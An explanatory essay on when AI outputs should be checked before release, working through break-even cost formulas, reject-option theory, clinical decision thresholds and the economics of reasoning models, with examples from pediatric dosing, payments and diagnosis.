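# Fast or verified: how the cost of a mistake should set the checking of AI outputs

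## What is being chosen, and what the choice depends on

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get some of their answers wrong. Anyone who builds a product on a language model has to decide whether to pass its answers on straight away or have a person, a program or another model check them first. Checking takes time and money but should let fewer mistakes through. The same decision arises for AI systems whose output is a bank transfer, a reading of a scan or a command to a car's brakes.

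A film fan might ask a model what year a film came out, and a nurse might ask the same model how much of a painkiller to draw up for a child. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) includes a question like the nurse's. A doctor has ordered 10 mg of dipyrone per kilogram for a 10 kg child, and the bottle holds 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the right answer is 0.4 ml.

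Suppose the model gets 2% of both the film questions and the dose questions wrong. (The 2% is illustrative. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models' wide coverage still comes with a high rate of false answers, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).) Out of a thousand people who ask about a film, 20 get the wrong year. Few of them will act on it, and anyone who doubts it can look it up. Out of a thousand doses, 20 are wrong, and a misplaced decimal point can turn 0.4 ml into 4 ml. People also make this mistake without AI. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors, five of which led to ten times the intended infusion rate. Infants and young children also cannot recognise, question or refuse a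 wrong recommendation, as *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* points out.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models to hold back when they are unsure. Its scoring gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is large in fields where wrong answers do serious harm. With λ at 1, which might suit the film, a model that is right 98% of the time averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points per question. With λ at 100, which might suit the dose, the same model averages 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and the nurse would do better with no answer. The average is negative whenever λ is above 49.

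A 2% error rate in doses is not necessarily worse than what hospitals have now. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, pooled observational studies from 29 countries or regions and estimated that 28% of prescriptions had at least one error. That estimate is rough, because the studies defined errors differently and their results varied widely (one found 1.5%, another 65.6%). Still, the comparison that matters to a designer is between the unchecked answer and the same answer after a check, and a low error rate does not settle it.

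### Fast answers and verified answers

A *fast answer* is an output released as soon as the model produces it, and a *verified answer* is one released only after a separate check. Neither term implies that an answer is right or wrong. Most of the fast answers about films are right, and a poor check will let wrong answers through. The distinction also doesn't depend on how long an answer takes. Software in an infusion pump can verify a programmed rate against a preset limit almost instantly, while a model that works for ten minutes and then releases its result unchecked has still given a fast answer.

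Of three ways to put more resources into an answer, only adding an independent check is verification. People often confuse it with the other two, using a larger model and letting the model reason for longer.

A larger model usually makes fewer mistakes. In Levin and colleagues' mid-2024 test, ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine dose calculations right, while Llama 3 8B, a small model, got about two thirds right and 101 nurses averaged 93%. Those models are now old, and nine questions are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from zero. Still, a hospital that replaced the small model with one of the others would expect fewer wrong doses, though it would have no better way of noticing the ones that remained.

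Longer reasoning is easier to mistake for checking, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps and often go back over a result before they answer. But the same model produces both the result and the second look. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives the theoretical reason why this matters. When an answer is an arbitrary fact that nobody could infer from the question, such as a person's birthday, further computation by a fixed model cannot add information about the truth that the model lacked. In the paper's tests, most models showed no consistent gain from longer reasoning. The year of a film is also an arbitrary fact. The dose depends partly on arithmetic, so longer reasoning can help more there, because going over the steps again can expose a slip. Like a larger model, longer reasoning lowers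 the probability of error without testing the output.

An independent check uses something outside the model that produced the answer, such as a table of maximum doses, a calculator, a pharmacist or a different model. It can happen partway through an answer. If a model looks up the maximum dose in a drug reference while it reasons, it has checked its result independently, but only against that maximum. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) note a similar limit in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, where they write that tools that run code typically certify narrow aspects of an output.

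Independence also comes in degrees. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) divides an AI reviewer's independence into four conditions: it has not seen the conversation that produced the output, it reviews once with no memory of earlier rounds, it is not subordinate to the producer, and it is a different model. In Song's experiment, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text, one fresh review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The different model may simply have been a better reviewer, and Song concedes that the design cannot separate that explanation from the benefit of using a different model.

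Asking a model whether it is sure of its own answer is a weak check. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) judge answers to questions about medical images. When judging their own answers in a fresh session, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average, and all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) offers the explanation that self-checks measure a model's internal state, not its agreement with the truth, so an error ingrained by training comes back every time. This probably doesn't apply to all self-checks, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained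 to do so.

### The quantities in the decision

The *probability of error* is the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong. It depends on both the model and the kind of question, so a model's error rate on film trivia is weak evidence of its error rate on questions about doses.

The *cost of error* is the loss, in money or some other stated unit, that follows when somebody acts on a wrong output. The *cost of delay* is the loss from waiting for an output. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express both as the price a user would pay, either to avoid one error or to save one second. By their rough guesses, an error in a hospital's medical notes costs more than $100 and a minute's wait perhaps $1. For the search box of an online shop, an error costs perhaps $1, but every extra tenth of a second drives customers away. One cost can therefore be high where the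 other is low. A price per second assumes that every second of delay costs the same, but many delays cost almost nothing until a deadline and a great deal after it, as with a payment that has to arrive by the end of the day.

Two rates describe the check. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 pediatric cases, half with a medication error, and asked several AI systems to find the errors. In English, GPT-5 caught 27 of the 30 errors, a catch rate of 90%, and wrongly flagged 8 of the 30 error-free cases, a false alarm rate of about 27%.

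At those rates, the check flags 18 of the 20 wrong doses in the thousand and misses 2. It also flags about 261 of the 980 correct ones. A pharmacist who reviews every flag looks at about 279 doses to find 18 mistakes, and if she corrects them all, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong dose is and what her time costs. The rates would probably be worse on real prescriptions, because the 60 cases were tidy, complete and never contained more than one error.

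Abu-Farha and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a sound prescription that the check flags, while Jin and colleagues use it to mean a wrong answer that the check accepts. The 71.0% false positive rate that Jin and colleagues report therefore corresponds to a catch rate of 29%.

A designer can use these quantities and the price of the check to calculate the *break-even loss*. If an error would cost more than this, the check is worth its price and delay.

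The choice also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If it can, the harm is limited to the effort of noticing and repairing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to act as well as reply, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, the company's own model, Claude, made the classifications, and almost half of the actions came from software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. A reversible mistake also stays minor only if somebody spots it in time, as when a nurse corrects a wrong figure on a chart before giving the drug.

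### Confidence and escalation

An average error rate treats all thousand doses alike, but a designer who could tell which answers were likely to be wrong could check those and release the rest. The obvious signal to use is the model's own stated confidence, which helps only if the model is well calibrated. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are right. Current models are often poorly calibrated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families, when asked to state their confidence on factual questions, consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers.

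Even perfect calibration may not help much. A model that is right about 98% of doses and attaches "98% sure" to every dose is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use those scores to work out which 2% to recheck. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing quality sharpness, meaning that the scores are often near 0 or 1 and seldom in the middle.

Given scores that are both calibrated and reasonably sharp, a designer can set an *acceptance threshold*, the estimated probability of being correct above which an output goes out unchecked. A threshold of 95% might do for films but would be reckless for doses. Outputs below the threshold can go to *escalation*, which means passing an output or a question to a slower and more reliable model, check or person, as when a junior doctor rings a consultant. Escalation does not always end in verification. If a small model passes the question to a larger one,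 whose reply goes straight to the user, that reply is still a fast answer. The designer may also have several checks to choose from. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies how to combine cheap, fallible checks with an expensive one that is always right, so as to minimise spending while keeping wrong acceptances and wrong rejections under set limits.

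### Four uses compared

The entries below are rough judgements, meant to show how the quantities combine.

| Use | Cost of error | Cost of delay | Can the mistake be undone? | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Close to nothing; the user drops a bad idea | Small, but it recurs at every turn and breaks concentration | Yes, by ignoring it | A fast answer |
| A payment | Up to the whole sum, plus the work of recovering it | Low for minutes or hours, then a jump at the deadline | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time or the recipient cooperates | A check that finishes before the deadline |
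| A diagnosis | From a wasted appointment to a death | Low for a long-standing complaint, very high for a suspected stroke | In part; doctors can change a treatment but cannot give back lost time | A check, for as long as the patient can safely wait |
| Emergency braking | Injury or death if the car fails to brake; a possible rear-end collision if it brakes for nothing | Extreme; at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second | No | Immediate action |

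Emergency braking gets almost no checking at the moment of decision, even though a mistake there would be the most harmful of the four cases, because waiting for a check would in effect mean not braking. Engineers have to do the checking earlier, during months of testing the system against recorded and staged hazards. When there is no time to finish a check, the system uses a *fallback action*, a simple action that its designers already have good reason to think acceptably safe.

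Medicine has similar cases. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the emergency dose of adrenaline as 0.01 ml per kilogram of body weight when injected into muscle, or 0.1 ml per kilogram of a dilution ten times weaker when injected into a vein, and warns that confusing the two can be fatal. A long delay during a resuscitation can also be fatal. A hospital can avoid choosing between speed and checking by working out the volumes for each body weight in advance and having a pharmacist check the list. The nurse at the bedside can then read off a verified volume immediately.

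## How the costs decide whether a check is worth its time

A check takes time on every output but prevents harm only when it catches a wrong one. To decide whether the check is worthwhile, a designer has to compare the time it takes with the harm it prevents, both averaged over all outputs.

### The break-even loss

Without a check, errors cost p·L per answer on average, where p is the probability that an answer is wrong and L is the cost of an error. A check has a catch rate d and a false alarm rate f. It costs c per answer to run, including the cost of the delay, and each flagged answer costs a further r to handle. Every answer falls into one row of this table.

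| Answer | Share of all answers | Cost on top of c |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the check flags it | p·d | r |
| Wrong, and the check misses it | p·(1 − d) | L |
| Correct, but the check flags it | (1 − p)·f | r |
| Correct, and the check passes it | (1 − p)·(1 − f) | Nothing |

The average cost per answer with the check is c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·r. Checking pays when that is less than p·L, which rearranges to:

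p·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·r

On the left is the saving. The check catches an error in a share p·d of all answers, and each catch replaces a loss of L with a handling cost of r. On the right is the cost of running the check plus the cost of handling correct answers that it flagged for nothing. Solving for L gives the break-even loss:

L = r + (c + (1 − p)·f·r) / (p·d)

Suppose a model gets 4% of its answers wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones. Each flag costs $5 to handle. The check takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $1 a minute, and uses $0.10 of computing, so the cost of running it, c, is $0.60 per answer. Handling false alarms adds 0.96 × 0.05 × $5 = $0.24, for a total of $0.84 per answer. The check catches an error in 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2% of answers, so the break-even loss from an uncaught error is $5 + $0.84 / 0.032 = $31.25.

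A wrong year for a film costs far less than that. Even if each error cost the user $1, a thousand unchecked answers would lose only $40. With the check, the same thousand would cost $1,008: $600 to run it, $400 to handle the 80 flags, and $8 for the 8 errors it missed. The check wouldn't be worth using even if it were free and instant, because handling a flag costs $5 and the error it prevents costs $1.

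For a $500 payment, however, the check is worth its time. If a wrong output sends the whole sum to a stranger and the bank can't get it back, a thousand unchecked payments lose $20,000. With the check they cost $600 + $400 + 8 × $500 = $5,000, a saving of $15 per payment. Errors that the check missed account for $4,000 of that $5,000. A check that caught 90% of errors would save almost $2 more per payment, so it would be worth nearly two more minutes of waiting.

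The break-even loss also depends heavily on the model's error rate. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the break-even loss rises from $31.25 to about $58, and at 0.1% it is about $1,067. Checking the $500 payment costs more than it saves once the model makes fewer than about one error in 466 payments. A designer who upgrades the model should recalculate the break-even loss, although measuring an error rate that low takes thousands of graded outputs.

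False alarms strongly affect whether a check is worth running, because most answers are correct and any of them can trigger one. In Abu-Farha and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 90% of errors and raised false alarms on about 27% of correct answers. With the other figures unchanged, those rates give a break-even loss of between $57 and $58. An error therefore has to cost nearly twice as much as in the example before the check is worth running, even though GPT-5's catch rate is higher.

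The formula is optimistic in assuming that whoever handles a flagged error corrects it. If that person overlooked one in ten, the saving would shrink to p·d·(0.9·L − r) and the break-even loss would rise to $34.72. The formula also treats all errors as equally costly, but a check that caught 80% of errors could still be useless if those were spelling slips and the rest were tenfold overdoses. Where the losses differ a lot, the designer should add up the losses the check would prevent, not just count the errors.

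### Release, check or discard

So far every answer has had the same 4% chance of being wrong. A designer with a separate estimate for each answer can treat the answers differently. She can also discard an answer, leaving the user to find out some other way.

Let w be the probability that a particular answer is correct and B the value of a correct answer to the user, compared with no answer at all. To keep the algebra short, assume that the check makes no mistakes. The three options are then worth the following on average:

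- Releasing the answer is worth w·B − (1 − w)·L.
- Discarding it is worth 0.
- Checking it, and releasing it only if it is correct, is worth w·B − c.

Checking is better than releasing when (1 − w)·L is greater than c, that is, when w is below 1 − c/L. Checking is better than discarding when w·B is greater than c, that is, when w is above c/B. So the designer should discard the answer if w is below c/B, release it if w is above the acceptance threshold, 1 − c/L, and check it if w is in between.

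If a check costs $2 and a correct answer is worth $20, the designer discards any answer with less than a 10% chance of being right. When a wrong answer costs $5, the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. When it costs $500, the threshold is 1 − 2/500 = 0.996. Checking an answer that is 95% likely to be correct is worth $17 in both cases. Releasing it unchecked is worth $18.75 when an error costs $5, and −$6 when an error costs $500.

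If a check is error-free, the cost of a mistake doesn't affect the lower limit, because the check stops every wrong answer, however harmful. If the check can miss mistakes, the cost does affect the limit, because any wrong answer it misses still causes harm.

A check is never worth running when c exceeds B·L/(B + L), because the band between the two limits disappears. That threshold is $4 when an error costs $5 and about $19 when it costs $500. Above it, the designer should release the output without a check if w is above L/(B + L), which is a little over 96% for the $500 error, and otherwise discard it.

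Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they built machines to read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine outputs no character. By 1970 Chow had an optimal rule for when to reject and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Machine-learning researchers now call the rejection rule Chow's rule and the option to withhold an answer the reject option.

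In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the system rejects an answer when its probability of error exceeds a ratio. The numerator is the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a correct answer, and the denominator is the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs L, and rejecting means running an error-free check at cost c, the ratio is c/L, which gives the acceptance threshold above. If rejecting means discarding the answer rather than releasing it, and a correct answer counts as a gain of B, the ratio becomes B/(B + L). Many papers set the cost of an error to 1. The system then rejects when its most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

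*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. This rule accounts for errors of different sizes. For example, a dose might be 97% likely to be right, 2% likely to be slightly off at a cost of $10, and 1% likely to be ten times too high at a cost of $10,000. The expected loss is $0.20 + $100 = $100.20, nearly all of it from the least likely outcome. A second dose with the same 97% confidence, but where any error would cost only $10, would have an expected loss of $0.30, so it would be a mistake to use the same confidence threshold for accepting both.

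All of this depends on knowing the probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's analysis takes them as known, that in real problems they usually aren't, and that earlier work found the rule to perform poorly when the estimates are badly off. This is a serious problem for the highest thresholds. With $500 at stake, a model that reports 99.8% confidence clears the threshold of 0.996. If it is right only 98% of the time at that level, each unchecked answer carries an expected loss of $10, which a $2 check would have prevented. Designers can partly avoid this problem by learning thresholds from past results instead of trusting the stated probabilities.

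### When a check cannot change the decision

Doctors who suspect a disease have the same three options: leave the patient untreated, order a test, or treat straight away. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer described a *therapeutic threshold* in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. It is the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests to order is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the expected utilities behind it. If treatment gives a sick patient a benefit b and a healthy patient a harm h, treating and not treating have equal expected utility when the probability of disease is h/(b + h). This has the same form as L/(B + L), with treating in place of releasing.

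The threshold can be low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer adapted from an article by Sox, describes patients who may have a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) but are allergic to the contrast agent used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start anticoagulants if the probability of an embolism were only 5 to 10%. By the formula, a 5% threshold means they regard the benefit of treating an embolism as 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't have one.

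When a test is available, the single threshold is replaced by two. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a *testing threshold*, below which the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and a *test-treatment threshold*, above which she should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between them. Both depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

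The exercise test for coronary artery disease, the primer's running example, shows how this works with an imperfect check. The test is positive in about 70% of people with the disease and about 15% of people without it. If the doctor treats when the disease is more likely than not, the equations in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, which leave out the cost of the test itself, give a testing threshold of about 18% and a test-treatment threshold of about 74%.

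A man with typical angina has about a 90% chance of coronary disease before the test. A positive result raises it to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 76%. The doctor treats him either way, so the test is pointless. The test is equally accurate for a man with atypical angina, but it is useful for him because the result decides whether he gets treatment. His chance starts at about two thirds, and a positive result raises it to about 90% while a negative one lowers it to about 41%.

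Decision analysts call the general idea the *value of information*. *The Value of Information in War* credits it to Ronald Howard of Stanford in 1966 and defines the value as the expected gain from making better decisions with the information. In its example, a man in a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin it, so his expected loss without an umbrella is $50. Say an umbrella costs $20. Without a forecast, he should buy one. With a perfect forecast, he would buy it only on the one day in ten when it rains, which cuts his average spending from $20 to $2, so the forecast is worth $18. A vaguer forecast might only tell him whether the chance of rain is 5% or 15%. His expected loss without the umbrella would then be $25 or $75. Both are more than $20, so he would buy the umbrella either way, and the forecast is worth nothing to him even if it is accurate.

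An AI check can be worthless in the same way. A fraud review that finishes after the money has left and can't be recalled does nothing for that payment. If a nurse is going to calculate every dose by hand whatever the software flags, the flags add nothing to that dose either. (Both checks might still tell the designer how often the model is wrong, which could improve later decisions. The per-answer calculation leaves that benefit out.)

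If the designer would otherwise release an answer, even a perfect check can save no more than the expected loss, (1 − w)·L. For an answer that is 99% likely to be correct, with $500 at stake, the check is worth at most $5. An organisation that spends $20 of a specialist's time on each such answer loses money, unless a mistake costs it much more than the $500 it has estimated.

### How the cost of delay grows

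The 30-second check above cost $0.50 in delay because every minute cost $1. Real delays often don't cost the same amount every minute. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013, first published in 1997) distinguishes urgency, where the cost rises steadily with the wait, from a deadline. For urgency, *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013, first published in 1991) used a linear formula and an exponential one. The value of acting falls each second by a fixed amount in the linear formula, until it reaches zero, and by a fixed proportion of what remains in the exponential one.

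The check on the $500 payment shows how much the shape of the delay cost matters. Before subtracting any cost of delay, the check is worth $15.50 per payment, which is $15.84 in avoided losses minus $0.24 for false alarms and $0.10 for computing. The table compares three made-up costs of delay. In the decaying case, prompt payment is worth $100 at the start and loses 1% of its remaining value every minute, so the first minute costs about the same as in the linear case.

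| Cost of delay | After 30 seconds | After 15 minutes | After 45 minutes | After 2 hours | Longest wait that the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $1 a minute | $0.50 | $15 | $45 | $120 | 15.5 minutes |
| Decaying, from $100 | $0.50 | $14 | $36 | $70 | About 17 minutes |
| Deadline after one hour, then a $100 penalty | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | One hour |

The shape of the delay cost hardly matters for a 30-second check, but it determines whether a 45-minute check is worth doing. A person should review the payment for 45 minutes if there is a deadline in an hour, but not if the cost is linear or decaying. A decaying cost also has a maximum. If prompt payment were worth only $10 to begin with, waiting could never cost more than $10, so a check worth $15.50 would be worth doing however long it took.

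People often don't know exactly when the deadline is. Horvitz and Seiver represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible deadlines. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next hour, and missing it costs $100, each minute of waiting adds $1.67 to the expected cost. With this linear cost, the longest worthwhile check drops from an hour to about nine minutes. Finding out when the deadline is could therefore be worth more than a faster check.

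The cost of delay also depends on what can still be done later. Horvitz and Seiver define the *expected cost of delayed action* as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at the later time, and the two actions may differ. A company that misses the cut-off for ordinary transfers might be able to send an urgent one for an extra $12. Missing the deadline then costs $12 instead of $100, so the $15.50 check is worth finishing even if it runs late.

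Horvitz and Rutledge built their formulas into Protos, an experimental program that advised on medical emergencies and calculated when to stop computing. Protos estimated the probability of a disease from a network of linked symptoms and causes, starting with a wide range and gradually narrowing it. At each step it compared the expected benefit of computing further with the expected harm from the extra delay, and it stopped when the benefit no longer exceeded the harm. It also stopped if the whole range lay on one side of the treatment threshold, because more computing could no longer change the recommendation.

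To measure the harm of delay, they asked a decision maker to imagine a treatment that would cure him instantly but carried some chance of immediate, painless death. They then asked what chance of death would make him indifferent between this treatment and ordinary treatment after a given delay. He should accept a greater risk when the delay is longer, and the increase in risk measures the harm of the delay. They expressed this increase in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

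In one case, the patient had either a minor reaction or a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the same case less urgent, Protos computed for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation.

Another patient had very low blood pressure, from either heart failure or a loss of blood volume. The treatment for heart failure removes fluid, the treatment for lost blood volume adds it, and giving the wrong one is life-threatening. With the default figures, Protos took 115 seconds and recommended treating for heart failure. By then, further computing could not have changed the answer. Horvitz and Rutledge then changed the case so that the patient's blood pressure was even lower, which made the value of treating heart failure decay eight times as fast. Protos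 now gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had ruled out the alternative. If the decay rates are per second, waiting 115 seconds would have left about 40% of the value of treatment, compared with 79% after 30 seconds.

These were simplified cases, with costs supplied by an emergency physician who was one of the two authors, so they demonstrate a method but aren't evidence about patients. More urgency usually means less checking, but Horvitz and Rutledge found that it could sometimes make the program compute for longer. When a treatment loses value with time, the disease has to be more probable to justify it, so delay raises the treatment threshold. In some cases the threshold moved along with the narrowing range, which kept the decision close. A designer therefore can't assume that greater urgency always calls for less checking.

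### The same sum for reasoning models

Zellinger and Thomson applied this kind of arithmetic to language models in July 2025. Their question was whether to use a reasoning model or an ordinary one. Both give fast answers, but the trade is similar: more money and more waiting in exchange for fewer errors. They add up the cost of each query as follows:

cost per query = price of computing + price of delay × time taken + price of error × probability of error + price of abstaining × probability of abstaining

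The reasoning model is worth using when the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the extra cost of computing and waiting. Suppose it costs 2 cents more per question, takes a minute longer and gets 15 more questions right in every hundred. If waiting costs nothing, the model is worth using once an error costs more than $0.02 / 0.15, or about 13 cents. If waiting costs $10 a minute, that threshold rises to $10.02 / 0.15, or about $67, almost all of it due to the waiting rather than the computing.

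Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B) on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition-style math problems. They measured the price and time of each query through commercial services. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long.

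The paper gives inconsistent values for the break-even loss, the cost of an error above which reasoning models do better. When delay costs nothing, the break-even loss is $0.01 in the abstract but $0.20 in the figure that averages the models of each type. When delay costs $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results section.

The disagreement over cents makes little practical difference. If a mistake means redoing five minutes of work, it costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. The gap between $10 and $100 matters more. A firm whose staff time is worth $10 a minute and whose errors cost $50 would choose a reasoning model if the crossover is $10 and an ordinary model if it is $100. In the more detailed results section, the crossover is about $10 as long as delay costs no more than $5 a minute, so $100 looks like the safer figure when delay costs $10 a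 minute. Medical diagnosis, where the paper's malpractice-based estimate of the cost of an error is $100 to $1,000, would then favour a reasoning model even at $10 a minute.

Zellinger and Thomson generally advise using the most powerful model available for work that people would otherwise do, because the cost of errors will usually be far greater than the cost of computing. That seems reasonable for the range of prices they studied. They excluded uses such as popular web applications, where a fraction of a second matters. The models may also have been trained on some of the questions, which came from the published training portion of MATH.

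All six models are now out of date, and there appears to be no newer comparison that puts a price on both errors and delay. The closest is *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), which analyses 151 runs of models on seven benchmarks, using prices from May 2026. Its efficiency score is the gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points, divided by the ratio of tokens (the chunks of text that a model generates) with reasoning to tokens without it. A five-point gain for five times the tokens scores 1, and anything above 1 counts as highly efficient.

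Average scores were above 1 for competition mathematics, programming and following complicated instructions. They were low for two difficult question sets that Wani and colleagues class as knowledge recall, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning adds little when the answer is an arbitrary fact. Gains shrank as reasoning effort increased. Moving GPT-5.5 from its "high" to "extra high" setting raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 0.3 percentage points, and in some other cases more reasoning lowered accuracy.

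Reasoning can be worth the money even when its score is low, because the score leaves out the cost of an error. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 1 cent and a reasoning model uses five times the tokens to gain half a percentage point in accuracy, which gives it a score of 0.1. If the wait doesn't matter, the extra 4 cents is worth spending whenever an error costs more than $8. When an error would lose a $500 payment, reasoning saves $2.50 on average. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that users who value accuracy differently can move the cut-off. All three work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and they also argue that running models on one's own hardware can make costly reasoning affordable. That is a reason for some caution about their cost comparisons, though the score doesn't depend on prices.

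Another measure combines price and accuracy but leaves out the cost of error. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol and colleagues, calculates the expected cost of one correct solution by dividing the price of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 2 cents. One that costs 5 cents and is right 90% of the time comes to about 5.6 cents, so it looks like worse value. By this measure, small models were cheapest for basic quantitative tasks, large models for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems. Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, where a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, and self-refinement, where it revises its own work, and found that the small gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost.

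Zellinger and Thomson object that the measure, by dividing by the success rate, assumes that a model that is right half the time will need two attempts on average. That holds if every attempt is on a new question, but a model that has failed a question once may well keep failing it, so repeated attempts don't reliably produce a correct answer. They also object that the measure in effect sets a single price of error for every use, even though a mistake in a diagnosis costs far more than one in customer support.

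Cost-of-pass also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct solution. If each attempt needs an error-free check costing $0.60, the cheaper model costs $0.61 / 0.5 = $1.22 per correct solution and the more expensive one costs $0.65 / 0.9 = $0.72. The ranking reverses because every wrong attempt now needs a check too, and the cheaper model makes more wrong attempts.

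## Estimating what a wrong answer costs

Once a designer knows the break-even loss of a check, she has to compare it with the loss an error would cause. For example, a clinic that uses a language model to write appointment letters can list what might happen if a letter gives the wrong date, how often each outcome would follow, and what each person affected would lose.

| What happens after the wrong letter | Share of wrong letters | Loss to the clinic | Loss to the patient |
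|---|---|---|---|
| The patient notices and phones | 70% | $5 | $5 |
| The patient comes on the wrong day and has to rebook | 29% | $100 | $100 |
| The patient misses the appointment and a serious illness gets worse | 1% | $1,000 | $20,000 |

On average, a wrong letter costs the clinic $42.50 and the patient $232.50, or $275 in total. About three quarters of that comes from the 1% of cases in which an illness gets worse.

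The share of errors that somebody notices in time is often the hardest figure to estimate. Aircraft manufacturers face the same problem when they rely on pilots to correct a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) asks manufacturers to verify that the system alerts the crew, that the crew will recognise the alert, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. It also says that putting a probability on crew errors is not currently feasible. The clinic's 70% is similarly doubtful unless it comes from records of real letters.

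The clinic should also leave out of its estimate any check it has not yet decided to add. If it assumed a receptionist would catch most of the wrong dates, its estimate of the loss would fall, and hiring the receptionist would look less worthwhile than it is.

Making errors easier to notice is sometimes cheaper than checking for them. If the letters also gave the day of the week and the reason for the visit, perhaps 90% of patients would notice a wrong date. If the other outcomes stayed in the same proportions to one another, the average loss would fall from $275 to about $98.

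### A price for a wrong diagnosis

Zellinger and Thomson use malpractice suits to estimate the cost of a wrong diagnosis. They set the cost of a suit at $500,000, rounded up from a mean payout of $485,348, and assume that two thirds of suits follow a genuine medical error.

They then need the number of suits per diagnosis. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim in any year, which works out at one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about one claim per 100,000 diagnoses. For the error rate, they start from an estimate that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year. Because one adult may receive several diagnoses in a year, they assume that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The price of an error is then:

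$500,000 × 2/3 × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = $333

In other words, one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a suit costing $500,000 and the other 1,499 cost nothing, for an average of about $333 per wrong diagnosis. The same passage first gives the cost as about $1,000 and doesn't explain the difference.

The difference could change a decision. Suppose a specialist's second opinion costs $20 per diagnosis, and the other figures are the same as in the earlier break-even example (a 4% error rate, an 80% catch rate, a 5% false alarm rate and a $5 handling cost). The break-even loss is then $637.50, so the second opinion is worth its price if an error costs $1,000, but not if it costs $333.

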